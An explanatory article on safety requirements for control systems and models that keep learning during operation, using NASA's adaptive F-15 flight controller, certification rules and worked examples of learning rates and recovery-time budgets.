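# Safety requirements for systems that learn during operation: recovery deadlines, limits on adaptation speed and unlisted failure modes

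## How a system learns while it operates

Most control software and most machine-learning models stop changing when they enter service. Their designers choose or train the numbers that govern their behaviour, test the result and release it. Some systems keep adjusting these numbers while they run. Control engineers call this adaptive control and have worked on it for well over half a century, mainly for aircraft. Machine-learning researchers call it online or continual learning.

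Online learning means changing a system's parameters during operation, using the data that operation produces. In a neural network, these parameters are the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Online learning may let an aircraft with a damaged tail, or a robot with a worn motor, keep working under conditions that no designer foresaw. But the system in use is then not quite the one that engineers tested. A safety requirement for it must specify what has to stay true while the parameters change, how soon the system must be safe again after something breaks, how fast it may change, and what should happen when it fails in a way that nobody listed.

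### A jammed tail surface

On a fighter such as the F-15, most of the power to pitch the nose up or down, and to roll, comes from the stabilators, a pair of horizontal tail surfaces that pivot as a whole. If the left one jams, only the right one moves when the pilot pulls the stick. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes flights of a NASA aircraft with this failure simulated. A pitch command produces half the expected pitching moment and a considerable uncommanded rolling moment.

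The controller on that aircraft contains a reference model, a short set of equations that converts the pilot's stick movement into the pitch rate a well-behaved aircraft would show. A fixed control law uses a simplified description of the aircraft's aerodynamics to calculate which surface movements should produce that pitch rate, then corrects for any remaining error. This works well when discrepancies are modest. But the description is still of an aircraft with two working stabilators, and after the jam the measured pitch rate falls short of the desired one every time the pilot pulls back on the stick.

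A small neural network, little more than a weighted sum, then computes an extra command for the fixed controller. The pitch network has seven inputs, including the pitch command, the current error, the angle of attack and a constant. The software multiplies each input by its own weight and adds up the products to get the command. Similar networks with six and ten weights serve roll and yaw. The software changes the weights until the error shrinks, using only the error itself, so the network can adapt to a jammed stabilator without a report of the jam.

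### The update rule

In its simplest form the rule for changing a weight is:

new weight = old weight + gain × error × input

The error is the desired response minus the measured one. The input is the signal that the weight multiplies. The adaptation gain sets how much the weight changes for a given error.

This example uses invented numbers to show how the rule works. The pilot commands a pitch acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. The damaged aircraft delivers half of whatever the controller commands, so it delivers 5, and the error is 5. The network has a single weight, which starts at zero. Its input is the pilot's command, 10, and the gain is 0.002. The first update changes the weight to 0 + 0.002 × 5 × 10 = 0.1. The network now adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 to the command, so the controller commands 11, the aircraft delivers 5.5, and the error falls to 4.5. A second update adds 0.09 to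 the weight and reduces the error to 4.05. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining error, and the weight approaches 1, the value at which the network doubles the command and the aircraft delivers the full 10.

The NASA software updated its weights every 0.0125 seconds. At that pace, the error in the example would fall by 90% in 22 updates, or 0.275 seconds. Learning is slower on a real aircraft because the aircraft takes time to respond to each command and its sensors are noisy. Raising the gain speeds up learning, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate.

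Because the rule multiplies the error by the input, a weight doesn't change when its input is zero and it contributed nothing to the command. The multiplication also keeps the direction of learning right when the pilot pushes instead of pulls. Command and error both turn negative, so their product stays positive and the weight keeps growing towards 1. The same rule corrects the unwanted roll, because the roll network has the pitch command among its inputs. If the aircraft rolls at +4 when the desired roll is zero, the error is −4, and with the same gain and a pitch command of 10, the weight on that input changes by −0.08. After enough updates, every pull on the stick also produces a small roll command that counters the unwanted roll.

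The version that flew also had a damping term and a dead zone. The damping term helps to contain the growth of the weights, as Burken, Hanson and colleagues explain in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The dead zone is a band of small errors within which the weights do not change, so that the network would not keep adapting to a healthy aircraft.

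The formula also applies outside aircraft. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues observe in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that nearly all learning algorithms suitable for use in operation change the previous value by a gain times some learning error. In machine learning, the gain is called the learning rate. Large networks need more calculation to find each weight's share of the error, but the update that follows has the same form.

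### Learning a correction or learning a model

The network in the example learns a correction and adds it to a fixed controller. Engineers call this direct adaptation. *The NASA F-15 Intelligent Flight Control Systems*, a summary of the project, stresses that such a controller reduces the error whatever its cause, without estimating any property of the aircraft.

The other common design, indirect adaptation, learns a model of the aircraft and recomputes the controller from it. In the example above, the model would contain an estimate of the pitch acceleration the aircraft delivers per unit of command. Before the jam, the estimate is 1. After it, the model predicts 10 and the sensors measure 5. The error is now measured minus predicted, or −5, and the same rule with the same gain moves the estimate from 1 to 0.9. The controller divides the desired acceleration by the estimate, so it commands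 10 / 0.9, or about 11.1. As the estimate approaches its true value of 0.5, the command approaches 20, the same as in the first design, and the aircraft delivers 10. NASA tried both designs on the same aircraft. According to Burken and colleagues, the first phase of flights identified aerodynamic parameters and the second used learned corrections.

The difference matters for safety because an indirect design produces numbers with a physical meaning. An engineer can say in advance that the effectiveness of a tail surface should lie between zero and its healthy value, and treat an estimate outside that range as a sign that learning has gone wrong. Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues (2016) recommend such ranges for estimated parameters in *Verification of Adaptive Systems*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and warn that establishing them may be infeasible for direct designs.

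Indirect designs also have a weakness. A model can only learn from variation, and once control is good, the commands hardly change and the data are mostly sensor noise. Jacklin and colleagues point out that the algorithm may then fit the noise and its estimates tend to drift towards zero if left alone. Engineers can switch learning off at these times or add small deliberate disturbances to the commands, but both remedies are hard to verify. A learned correction avoids this problem because it stops changing when the error vanishes, but it can keep growing in response to errors it cannot remove, such as those caused by delays in the flight computer.

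### Gain scheduling and frozen models

Aircraft controllers already change their behaviour in flight without learning, usually through gain scheduling. Engineers design a conventional controller, work out a set of gains for each of many combinations of airspeed, altitude and aircraft configuration, and store the sets in a table. In flight the computer looks up the set that fits the current conditions, sometimes interpolating between neighbouring sets. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) explains that this kind of controller is much easier to approve than one that learns, because at any one flight condition it is an ordinary fixed controller, and engineers can test each set of gains in simulation and in flight at the condition for which they chose it.

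The gain table has no entry for the jammed stabilator. Airspeed and altitude are the same before and after the jam, so the computer keeps selecting gains for a healthy aircraft. Jacklin notes that covering every degree of failure and damage would take an infinite set of conditions. The table would need separate entries, for example, for a stabilator stuck at zero, minus two or minus four degrees, for a surface with half its area gone, and for two faults at once. Gain scheduling therefore remains the better choice where the operating conditions are few and well understood, and online learning is worth considering only where they are not.

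A frozen model gets its weights from learning, but the learning ends before release. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a neural network that measures fuel in aircraft tanks, whose shapes are too irregular for a simple formula. Engineers trained the network on data from a detailed simulation, checked it against separate data, showed mathematically that its output stays well behaved between the test points, and then fixed the weights. The fixed network raises much the same concerns as other software, but it cannot adjust if the fuel sensors degrade in some new way.

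Behaviour can also change while the weights stay fixed. In *MAVEN* (2026), a four-rotor drone copes with added magnets and loss of thrust because its network takes recent flight history as input and infers from it how the drone now responds. A chatbot does something similar when it adopts a correction within a conversation. Neither is online learning in the sense used here, and a limit on how fast the weights may change would not affect either.

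### The vocabulary of safety

A jammed stabilator is a fault, meaning a defect or damage in the system or its equipment. A failure mode is a way a system can stop doing what it should. One fault may lead to several failure modes. The aircraft may pitch too slowly, roll when it should only pitch, or oscillate because the network overcorrects. A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as an uncommanded roll while flying close to another aircraft. A safe state is any condition within the limits where engineers expect no harm. Those limits are hard to define for a controller whose weights keep changing.

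Verification is the analysis and testing that shows whether software does what its designers intended. Validation tests the finished software against the requirements. Software can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements are badly written. Certification is an authority's formal decision that a product meets the applicable safety rules. In the United States, the FAA certifies civil aircraft and judges their flight software largely against an industry standard called DO-178.

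That standard does not ban learning. The problem is its assumption, stated by Wilkinson and colleagues, that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation begins. Jacklin reviewed each of the standard's demands and found most of them no harder for a learning controller to meet than for any other. The exceptions included the performance requirements, the verification plan and the test cases, which are the parts that establish whether the controller is safe. The FAA had certified no learning flight controller when Jacklin wrote in 2008, and Wilkinson and colleagues still found none in civil aviation in 2016.

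### Where online learning is in use

Outside civil aviation, adaptive systems have established uses in industrial plants and missile guidance, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards for its actions, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, find that most deployed systems still stop learning at release, and argue that they should not. One exception they cite is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers to riders. The system updates its estimates from the outcomes of its own matches, and it brought in more than $30 million a year in additional revenue. Lyft ran extensive experiments before releasing it worldwide, and the developers conceded that it is difficult to trust an algorithm that can update itself.

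*Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 192-gram quadrotor that adapts quickly during flight. The method is indirect, in that a neural network first learns the difference between a simple flight model and the measured motion, and the software then retrains the control policy, the network that issues the commands, inside the corrected model. One round takes about nine seconds, three for the model and six for the policy. The researchers tested the quadrotor with clipped propeller tips, with a 60-gram payload, and with both. In each case, the tracking error dropped sharply after one round. An undamaged quadrotor increased its top speed from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second within about 100 seconds of flight.

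These are laboratory results: a motion-capture system supplied the aircraft's position, and the learning ran on a desktop workstation. *Learning on the Fly* (Pan, Xing and colleagues, 2025) had already reported a related method that adjusts to unfamiliar disturbances within five seconds of training. In hovering tests with a large disturbance, the average error was about 0.1 metres with this method and 1.2 metres for the policy without adaptation.

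Software services mostly learn more slowly. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor. The model learns from whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. It handles over 400 million requests a day, and the company needs one and a half to two hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company extended the approach to its larger coding model, with a new version as often as every five hours. In each cycle, the company collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that the model processes) from users' sessions, converts the users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then tests the new version and releases it only if nothing has become significantly worse.

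This is frequent retraining, and its difference from continuous learning matters for safety requirements. The model that serves users has fixed weights between releases, while new weights are trained separately and tested before people depend on them. In the NASA aircraft, by contrast, the weights changed while they were helping to fly it. Wilkinson and colleagues draw a similar line between fully adaptive systems, which change continuously in operation, and partially adaptive ones, which change only periodically.

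An interval between updates does not by itself ensure that each update is tested before use. The Zurich quadrotor flies on a fixed policy while the workstation prepares the next one, yet Ren and colleagues describe no separate test before the new policy takes over. Language models may also come to learn at intervals during operation. In October 2026 Google researchers presented a method in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves what it picked up during use into its weights. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* points out that people still set the training rules for this process. The method is still research, but if a company deployed it, engineers could use the pause to test the new weights before the model resumed work. A flight controller that updates 80 times a second leaves no time for such a test, so engineers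 have to build the limits on its learning into the software before take-off.

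## What safety means for a system that keeps changing

Before engineers can build limits into learning software, they have to decide what the limits should protect. With ordinary flight software, they specify the required behaviour and then test whether the software achieves it. Testing before release is not enough for software that learns, because its behaviour can change afterwards.

### Specify, predict, verify

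Certification assumes that engineers can specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation, and a fixed controller fits that assumption. Suppose a pitch command of 10 degrees per second squared must produce an acceleration between 9.5 and 10.5 on a healthy aircraft. The engineers calculate the response, test the software and compare the test result with the calculation. If the software passes, it will pass the same test a year later because it has not changed.

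In the jammed-stabilator example, the network's single weight is zero on the day of the test, so a command of 10 produces an extra command of 0. One update after the jam, the same input produces 1, and once learning is complete it produces 10. Each output is correct at that moment. A tester who knows only the input can't tell which one to expect, because the answer depends on what the network has learned so far. Nobody tested the weight value that helps fly the aircraft after the jam. Wilkinson and colleagues see it as a basic obstacle that engineers cannot write down the expected result of a test without knowing the state that learning has reached.

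They also cannot test every state in advance. The pitch, roll and yaw networks on the NASA aircraft have 23 weights in total. Testing every combination of just five values per weight, at a single flight condition, would take 5<sup>23</sup> tests, or about 12 quadrillion. At a million tests per second, that would take almost 380 years and still leave the values between those five untested.

Engineers face a milder form of this problem with all software. To manage it, they sort inputs into classes that the software treats alike, test a few from each class, and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. In 2016, Wilkinson and colleagues knew of no equivalent technique for learned weights. They concluded that the difficulty of testing cannot be overcome unless mathematical analysis guides the tests.

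Learning can't always be verified by checking that the weights end up at the correct values, because often there is no single correct set. If two sensors on a wing always give the same reading, weights of 1 and 0 on their signals produce the same output as 0 and 1, or as 0.5 and 0.5. Jacklin suggests testing the learning algorithm on artificial aircraft models that have one known solution. This would show that the algorithm works under ideal conditions, but it can't verify a network with more weights than the data can determine.

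### Requirements that are only notionally known

Jacklin sorted the demands of DO-178B, then the current version of the flight-software standard, into 25 topics and judged six of them harder to satisfy for adaptive software. The six are the performance requirements, the detailed software requirements, the verification plan, the test cases, the overall certification plan and the records of the software's life cycle. The last two are harder partly because the other four are, and partly because engineers have no well-established procedures for designing and testing adaptive systems.

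Engineers can state much of the safety requirement for a fixed controller in established measures. The gain margin is the factor by which the controller's gain could rise before the aircraft became unstable, and the phase margin expresses how much extra lag it could tolerate. Both assume that the controller stays the same, so when learning changes the gains in flight, a margin calculated at one moment may not hold at the next. Jacklin therefore describes the requirements for adaptive controllers as "only notionally known". People agree on the general aim, such as restoring good handling after damage, but not on how much damage the controller must cope with, how good the handling must be, or how much worse the handling may become while the controller is still learning.

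Some developers disagree, and argue that existing methods can satisfy every guideline in the standard. Jacklin accepts that they can produce all the documents, but the standard contains no measure of whether a verification plan is good enough. The FAA and the designated engineering representative who works with it on the approval have to judge that, and they had no approved learning controller to compare a new one with.

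One remedy is to give the controller a narrower task. Jacklin points to an autopilot in Cirrus light aircraft with a button that levels the wings. It can recover the aircraft from 75 degrees of roll and 50 degrees of pitch. Its makers had it approved as a tool that the pilot chooses to use, not as an automatic adaptive controller. Such a narrow task is much easier to specify and test, but the narrower the task, the less the controller can do about unforeseen damage.

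To address the gap, regulators and researchers have stopped the learning before release, approved a limited set of changes in advance, or required certain properties to hold however the weights change.

### Freezing the weights before release

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, separates "learned AI", which stays the same in operation, from "learning AI", which keeps changing. Developers of learned AI can collect data in service and retrain the model, but they must show that each new version is safe before releasing it. The FAA acknowledges that this limits how often they can update the model. With learning AI, nobody can approve each version, so the safety argument has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats this as a research topic. It expects that such systems may need new regulations, such as rules for active monitoring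 or repeated certification. It also favours gaining early experience with AI on experimental aircraft and small drones.

This is not a legal ban, but it leaves a learning flight controller without an established route to approval for passenger aircraft.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. They cover supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). In September 2026 EASA had yet to respond to public comments on the proposal, but a concept paper from June had extended its work to reinforcement learning, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. This extension does not by itself move towards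 learning in service, because a developer can freeze a model trained by any of the three methods. EASA's first guidance on machine learning, in 2021, covered only models that stop learning before approval.

The industry standard is at a similar stage. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly preparing one on machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. It initially focuses on supervised learning that ends before release. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish it in June 2026, according to SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

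Freezing a system ensures that people use the same version that engineers tested, but part of the requirements gap remains. The FAA points out that designers cannot trace the thousands of weights in a large network back to higher-level requirements, as they can with designed software. This is true whether or not the weights later change.

Behdin and colleagues dispute the assumption that a frozen policy is safer than one that keeps learning. They grant that engineers can test a frozen policy exhaustively and catalogue its failures before release, but point out that conditions change afterwards. Equipment wears out, goals shift, new situations arise, and the system's own actions alter the conditions it meets. Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate as its joints wear. In a simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen policy failed as friction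 built up, while a policy that kept learning maintained its performance. They conclude that a frozen policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which has its own risks.

This is a good argument for updating a system, but the regulators allow updates. Under the FAA's approach, engineers could retrain a policy for worn equipment, test it and release it again. They would have time to do so when wear develops over several months, but not when a stabilator jams. The case for learning in service is therefore strongest where conditions can change faster than people can approve a new version.

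The evidence that Behdin and colleagues cite from deployed systems also concerns performance more than harm. After online training, Cursor's autocomplete model made 21% fewer suggestions and programmers accepted them 28% more often, but this is weak evidence about a system that could injure someone. Their position also applies only where a trustworthy measure of success remains available in service. Behdin and colleagues concede that a deteriorating sensor may supply misleading data and corrupt the learning. On an aircraft, the damage that makes learning necessary could also affect the sensors. A fixed controller reacts to a false reading only while it lasts, but a learning controller may build the error into its weights. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, likewise warns that errors can persist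 through updates.

### Approving a set of changes in advance

In the United States, the maker of a medical device can have planned changes authorised in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan with the application for the device. The plan describes the changes and how the maker will develop, test and install them, and includes an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. Congress wrote this into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on its use for AI in December 2024. The guidance covers both changes that people install and changes that software makes automatically.

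Suppose a company sells software that detects irregular heartbeats. Its plan might allow retraining on recordings from new patients, as long as each new version detects at least 95% of the irregular heartbeats in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than the original. If a version fails, the old one stays in use. Extending the software to a different heart disease would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

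The European Union's AI Act contains a similar provision for high-risk systems, which include many AI uses in medicine, hiring and credit. A substantial modification normally requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. Article 15(4) also requires measures against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. For example, if hospital software selects which scans a doctor examines and then learns only from those scans, the cases it wrongly passed over may go undetected.

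The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 where the AI is part of a product that other EU safety law already covers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Providers should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies to them.

Neither article applies directly to aircraft, for which the Act leaves the detailed rules to aviation law. EASA presents its proposal as a response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. That section includes Article 15's duty on feedback loops but not Article 43's exemption for planned changes.

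None of these rules sets a recovery deadline or a limit on the speed of learning. A manufacturer could put either into its change plan, and the regulator could then enforce it, but the manufacturer would first have to determine the figure. Existing US airworthiness rules come somewhat closer. They require quick pitching oscillations in large aircraft to be heavily damped. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that this typically means the oscillation becomes negligible within one cycle. The requirement covers how an aircraft settles after a disturbance such as a gust, but not how soon a controller must relearn to fly after a fault.

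A change plan works well when the people who write it know what kind of change is coming and have time to test the result. For a damaged aircraft, they have neither that knowledge nor the time. They could approve a range of weights, such as any value between 0 and 1.5, instead of a list of changes, but they would then have to show that every value in the range is safe, which testing alone cannot show.

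Small losses from planned changes can add up. If each version may be 1% less accurate than the one before, ten approved updates can reduce accuracy by almost 10% without any of them failing its test. A plan can prevent this by requiring a comparison of every version with the original, as in the heartbeat example.

### Criteria for a network that learns

The remaining approach accepts that the weights will change in ways nobody has listed, and specifies what must stay true throughout. In 2003 Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, proposed such a specification in the form of a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Theirs has one top goal, that the network performs its function with acceptable safety, and four criteria that support it:

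- The network computes the intended function, or a part of it for which engineers have dealt with all the hazards.
- Its observable behaviour is predictable and repeatable, including while it learns.
- It tolerates faulty inputs, meaning inputs outside the specified set. It either detects and suppresses them or keeps both its output and its weights in a safe state.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs, even when the input is wrong.

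Kurd and Kelly treat the criterion on faulty inputs as optional, because its importance depends on the application. The criterion on hazardous outputs is the easiest to enforce on a network that learns, since a fixed limit on the output works whatever the weights are. But the limit has to suit the situation, because a strong nose-down command that may save a stalling aircraft at high altitude may destroy one that is about to land.

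Repeatability is the criterion most directly relevant to learning. It concerns only inputs and outputs, so the weights may change as long as previously valid outputs do not become flawed. Kurd and Kelly add that a network must retain what it learned earlier when it adapts to a changing environment.

The jammed stabilator shows how hard this is to satisfy. Suppose the network has learned a weight of 1 and the surface then comes free. The pilot commands 10, the network adds another 10, and the healthy aircraft delivers 20. Before the jam, the same software responded correctly to the same command on the same aircraft. The error is now −10, so with a gain of 0.002 the first update lowers the weight from 1 to 0.8, and each later update removes a fifth of the remaining excess. In this simplified example, 90% of the excess disappears in 11 updates, or about 0.14 seconds, during which the aircraft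 responds too strongly.

The network has violated the criterion by forgetting a valid response, but it could compensate for the jam only by changing that response. A workable requirement about remembering has to specify the condition in which an output counts as valid. One such requirement might be that, whatever the network has learned, a healthy aircraft never overshoots the commanded response by more than a stated margin and returns to within 5% of it by a stated deadline.

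The criterion is easier to apply when there is a pause for testing. A company that updates a language model can run the new version on tasks that the old one handled correctly and reject it if the results are worse. This protects the behaviour that the tests cover, but other behaviour may still change unnoticed.

Kurd and Kelly did not test their criteria on a working system, and they acknowledge that constraints strong enough to support a safety argument may make the network much less useful. One constraint they mention is to allow learning only during development, so applying their criteria strictly may lead back to freezing the network.

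### Objectives for the learning process

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues for the FAA approaches the problem from the learning algorithm instead of the network's outputs. Its example is a flight controller that updates its parameters in the background but uses the new values only after a trigger, such as a pilot command or a detected failure. For this design the study proposes five safety objectives:

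1. During development, engineers ensure that the learning is stable and converges, meaning that the parameters settle. They write down the assumptions behind this, the permitted ranges and a maximum convergence time, and they specify what the system must do if a monitor raises an alarm.
2. During operation, stability and convergence continue to hold, with the help of range limiters and monitors.
3. The adaptive part controls the aircraft only when appropriate.
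4. Switching it on or off causes no dangerous jolt. The software can fade from one controller to the other, and the network can start learning before it takes effect.
5. The algorithm does not adapt to noise or drift away from a good solution when the commands contain too little information to learn from.

These objectives fill a gap in Kurd and Kelly's criteria, which do not cover how fast or how smoothly a network should learn. A designer still needs the criteria as well, because a controller could satisfy all five objectives and yet respond too strongly when a jammed surface comes free, unless its trigger also detects that the fault has gone.

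The objectives can also conflict. A dead zone keeps the network from learning noise, but it also leaves small errors uncorrected. If the software ignores errors below 0.5, the aircraft may keep missing its commanded response by almost that much.

Wilkinson and colleagues name a maximum convergence time but give no figure, and their study is not FAA policy. They describe their table of objectives as incomplete, note that some necessary analysis tools did not exist, and recommend a trial on a real adaptive system. A more basic difficulty is that proofs of stability start from a mathematical description of the aircraft. Jacklin warns that if damage changes the aircraft, a proof based on the old description no longer establishes anything. Wilkinson and colleagues propose monitors that check the assumptions in flight. This helps when a sensor can detect the failed assumption, which is not certain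 with unforeseen damage.

### Sorting changes by their effect on safety

The amount of evidence a change needs depends on what the change can affect. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) sorts adaptations into four types and illustrates them with a water heater. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds. The software adjusts the heater's controller so that the water reaches a new target temperature within 60 seconds.

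| Type of adaptation | What engineers show before release | Water heater example |
|---|---|---|
| Type 0 | The change cannot interfere with any safety-critical function | A separate device cuts the power and closes a valve if the water is too hot |
| Type I | Every permitted setting is safe in all intended conditions | The software chooses among ten controller settings, none of which can overheat the water |
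| Type II | Every permitted setting is safe under stated conditions | The software uses a powerful setting only where the incoming water is fast and below 2 °C |
| Type III | The procedure for judging new settings is suitable, although the settings themselves are unknown | A neural network's new weights must pass a set of simulations before use |

A system that learns can still perform Type I adaptations. If learning only selects among the ten proven settings, a poor choice may waste energy but cannot scald anyone. There may even be infinitely many permitted settings, provided engineers have shown that all of them are safe. By this reasoning, a flight controller's adaptations are Type I if its weights cannot leave a region that engineers have proved safe. Without that proof, they are Type III. This is a strong reason to limit the range of the weights, since engineers can then make most of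 the safety argument before take-off.

Type III also depends on having enough time. The heater can run a series of simulations before it accepts new weights, whereas a flight controller that updates 80 times a second has time for only the simplest checks.

Diemert and Weber have tried the scheme only on this imaginary heater and say that it needs further validation. For a real heater they would probably recommend the separate shut-off device, which works because a heater without power is harmless. Shutting off an aircraft in flight would not make it safe, so any device that overrides its learning controller must be able to fly the aircraft.

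### Renewing a safety claim after an update

Some of the evidence for a system's safety remains valid after an update. Tests of the heater's separate shut-off device still hold, because the device does not depend on the weights. A proof that covers a range of weights still holds if the new weights are within that range and the proof's assumptions remain true. Test results for one set of weights stop being valid as soon as the weights change. Engineers can therefore reduce the work of renewing the safety claim by basing as much of it as possible on evidence that does not depend on particular weights.

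The Type III heater shows how a system might renew the rest. After new weights pass the simulations, the software installs them, adds the results to the safety case and restarts its count of warning signs. One sign is the time the water spends above 85.5 °C, which is within 5% of the limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the software resets the controller.

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from test results to the requirements themselves. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends a written contract for each learned component, stating the conditions under which the component should work, such as sensor quality and permitted delay, and the properties its output should have. Engineers keep the contract in numbered versions and revise it along with the model, its training data, its operating conditions and the evidence from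 use. Each safety claim then refers to a particular version of the model and of the contract. Engineers can check an update that changes only the model against the existing contract, but if the operating conditions have changed too, they have to reconsider what the contract should require.

This is a research agenda and not yet an established practice, and Zheng and colleagues list certification over a system's whole life among the open problems. If requirements can be revised to fit a changed model, developers will also be tempted to relax any that a new version fails, because this is usually easier than improving the model. Someone other than the developers should therefore approve changes to the contract.

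An automatic check can also share the errors of the learning it checks. Suppose a faulty thermometer reads 10 °C too low. The heater's network learns to heat the water more, and if the software also uses the thermometer's readings to update its simulator, the new weights will pass the simulations. The count of warning signs, which relies on the same thermometer, will stay low while the water overheats. A second thermometer, which the learning software neither reads nor adjusts, would expose the error. Diemert and Weber accept that the limits of automatic assessment leave some uncertainty about every Type III change.

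Updating a system also takes time. Cursor's autocomplete model can go one and a half to two hours without an update. A damaged aircraft may have only seconds to adapt, so its safety requirement has to state how many seconds adaptation can take.

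## Setting a deadline for recovery after a fault

Engineers derive the deadline from the physical process. They estimate how long the system would take to do harm after a fault if nothing intervened, then subtract the time needed for everything else that has to happen. The remainder is the time available for learning. The speed of the learning algorithm does not affect this deadline. If the deadline for an aircraft is three seconds and the algorithm needs five, the engineers have to change the algorithm, the aircraft or the range of faults they promise to cover.

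### From fault to harm

Chemical plants and cars already have requirements of this kind. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries, uses the term "process safety time" for the time between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event, if the safety system does not act. As Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) explains, this time is a property of the process only, so a better sensor or a faster computer does not lengthen it. The safety system has to detect the failure and complete its action within that time, allowing for any lag in the process.

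Suppose, with invented numbers, that a heated vessel bursts 60 seconds after its cooling fails, and that its pressure keeps rising for 15 seconds after the heating stops. The safety system then has to stop the heating within 45 seconds. A related standard, IEC 61508, ends the process safety time at this 45-second point, when the action has to be complete, according to the wording quoted in Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time*. Another definition ends it when the vessel bursts, at 60 seconds, so anyone who copies a figure from another document should check which definition it uses. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, from an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the response has to be quick enough under worst-case conditions.

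Refinery engineers also calculate the time from the trip point, the reading at which the safety system acts, to the failure itself, because less time remains once the system reacts (PTQ, *Revamps 2025 Issue*, 2025). Late detection can use up all of that time. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, tested two attack detectors for industrial plants and found that 72% and 80% of the detected attacks were already past the point of recovery.

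The equivalent for road vehicles is the fault tolerant time interval, which the vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 defines as the minimum time from a fault in an electrical or electronic system to a possible hazardous event. Engineers can record exactly when a fault occurs, but they have to judge when a drifting car becomes hazardous. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) proposes a collision hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from distance, relative speed, acceleration, visibility and similar factors. Engineers choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation, introduce the fault, and measure the time until the score crosses the threshold. The shortest time measured for a hazard becomes its interval. This makes the measurement more objective, but engineers still have to choose the threshold,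 and a situation they didn't test may have a shorter interval.

ISO 26262 also requires engineers to divide the interval among the steps of the response. According to Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman's *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019), the standard gives very little guidance on how to do so.

### A worked time budget

In this example with invented numbers, a fault leaves an aircraft's pitch angle 1 degree away from the commanded angle. At every moment, the error grows by half its current size per second. The aircraft may stall when the error reaches 10 degrees. After t seconds the error is e<sup>0.5t</sup> degrees, so it reaches 10 degrees after ln(10) / 0.5 ≈ 4.6 seconds.

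Three other steps need part of that time. A monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the fault, and the software takes 0.2 seconds to decide what to do. The engineers also reserve 1.0 second at the end for handing over to a simpler fallback controller with fixed settings, in case the learning fails.

| Step | Duration | Time since the fault | Error at the end of the step, if uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
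| Detection | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 1.3° |
| Decision | 0.2 s | 0.7 s | 1.4° |
| Learning | 2.9 s | 3.6 s | 6.1° |
| Handover | 1.0 s | 4.6 s | 10° |

The system has 2.9 seconds to recover by learning, or 232 updates at the NASA aircraft's rate of 80 per second. The table also shows when the handover to the fallback controller must begin. The error grows by almost 4 degrees in the last second, so the software must stop relying on learning when the error reaches about 6 degrees. If it waits until 10 degrees, the fallback controller takes over a second too late.

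The result depends heavily on the size of the initial error and how fast it grows. If the error starts at 2 degrees instead of 1, it reaches the limit in 3.2 seconds, which leaves 1.5 seconds for learning. If it starts at 1 degree but grows twice as fast, the total time falls by half, to 2.3 seconds, but the time for learning falls by almost four-fifths, to 0.6 seconds, because the other steps still take 1.7 seconds. If the error both starts at 2 degrees and grows twice as fast, no learning algorithm can meet the deadline, because the aircraft reaches the limit after 1.6 seconds, before the fallback controller can take over. The engineers would then need faster detection, a faster handover or a design in which the fault does less damage.

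Some controllers can start learning earlier. The NASA network needed no report of the jam, so in this example it could also learn during the first 0.7 seconds. The software would still have to detect in time that learning had failed.

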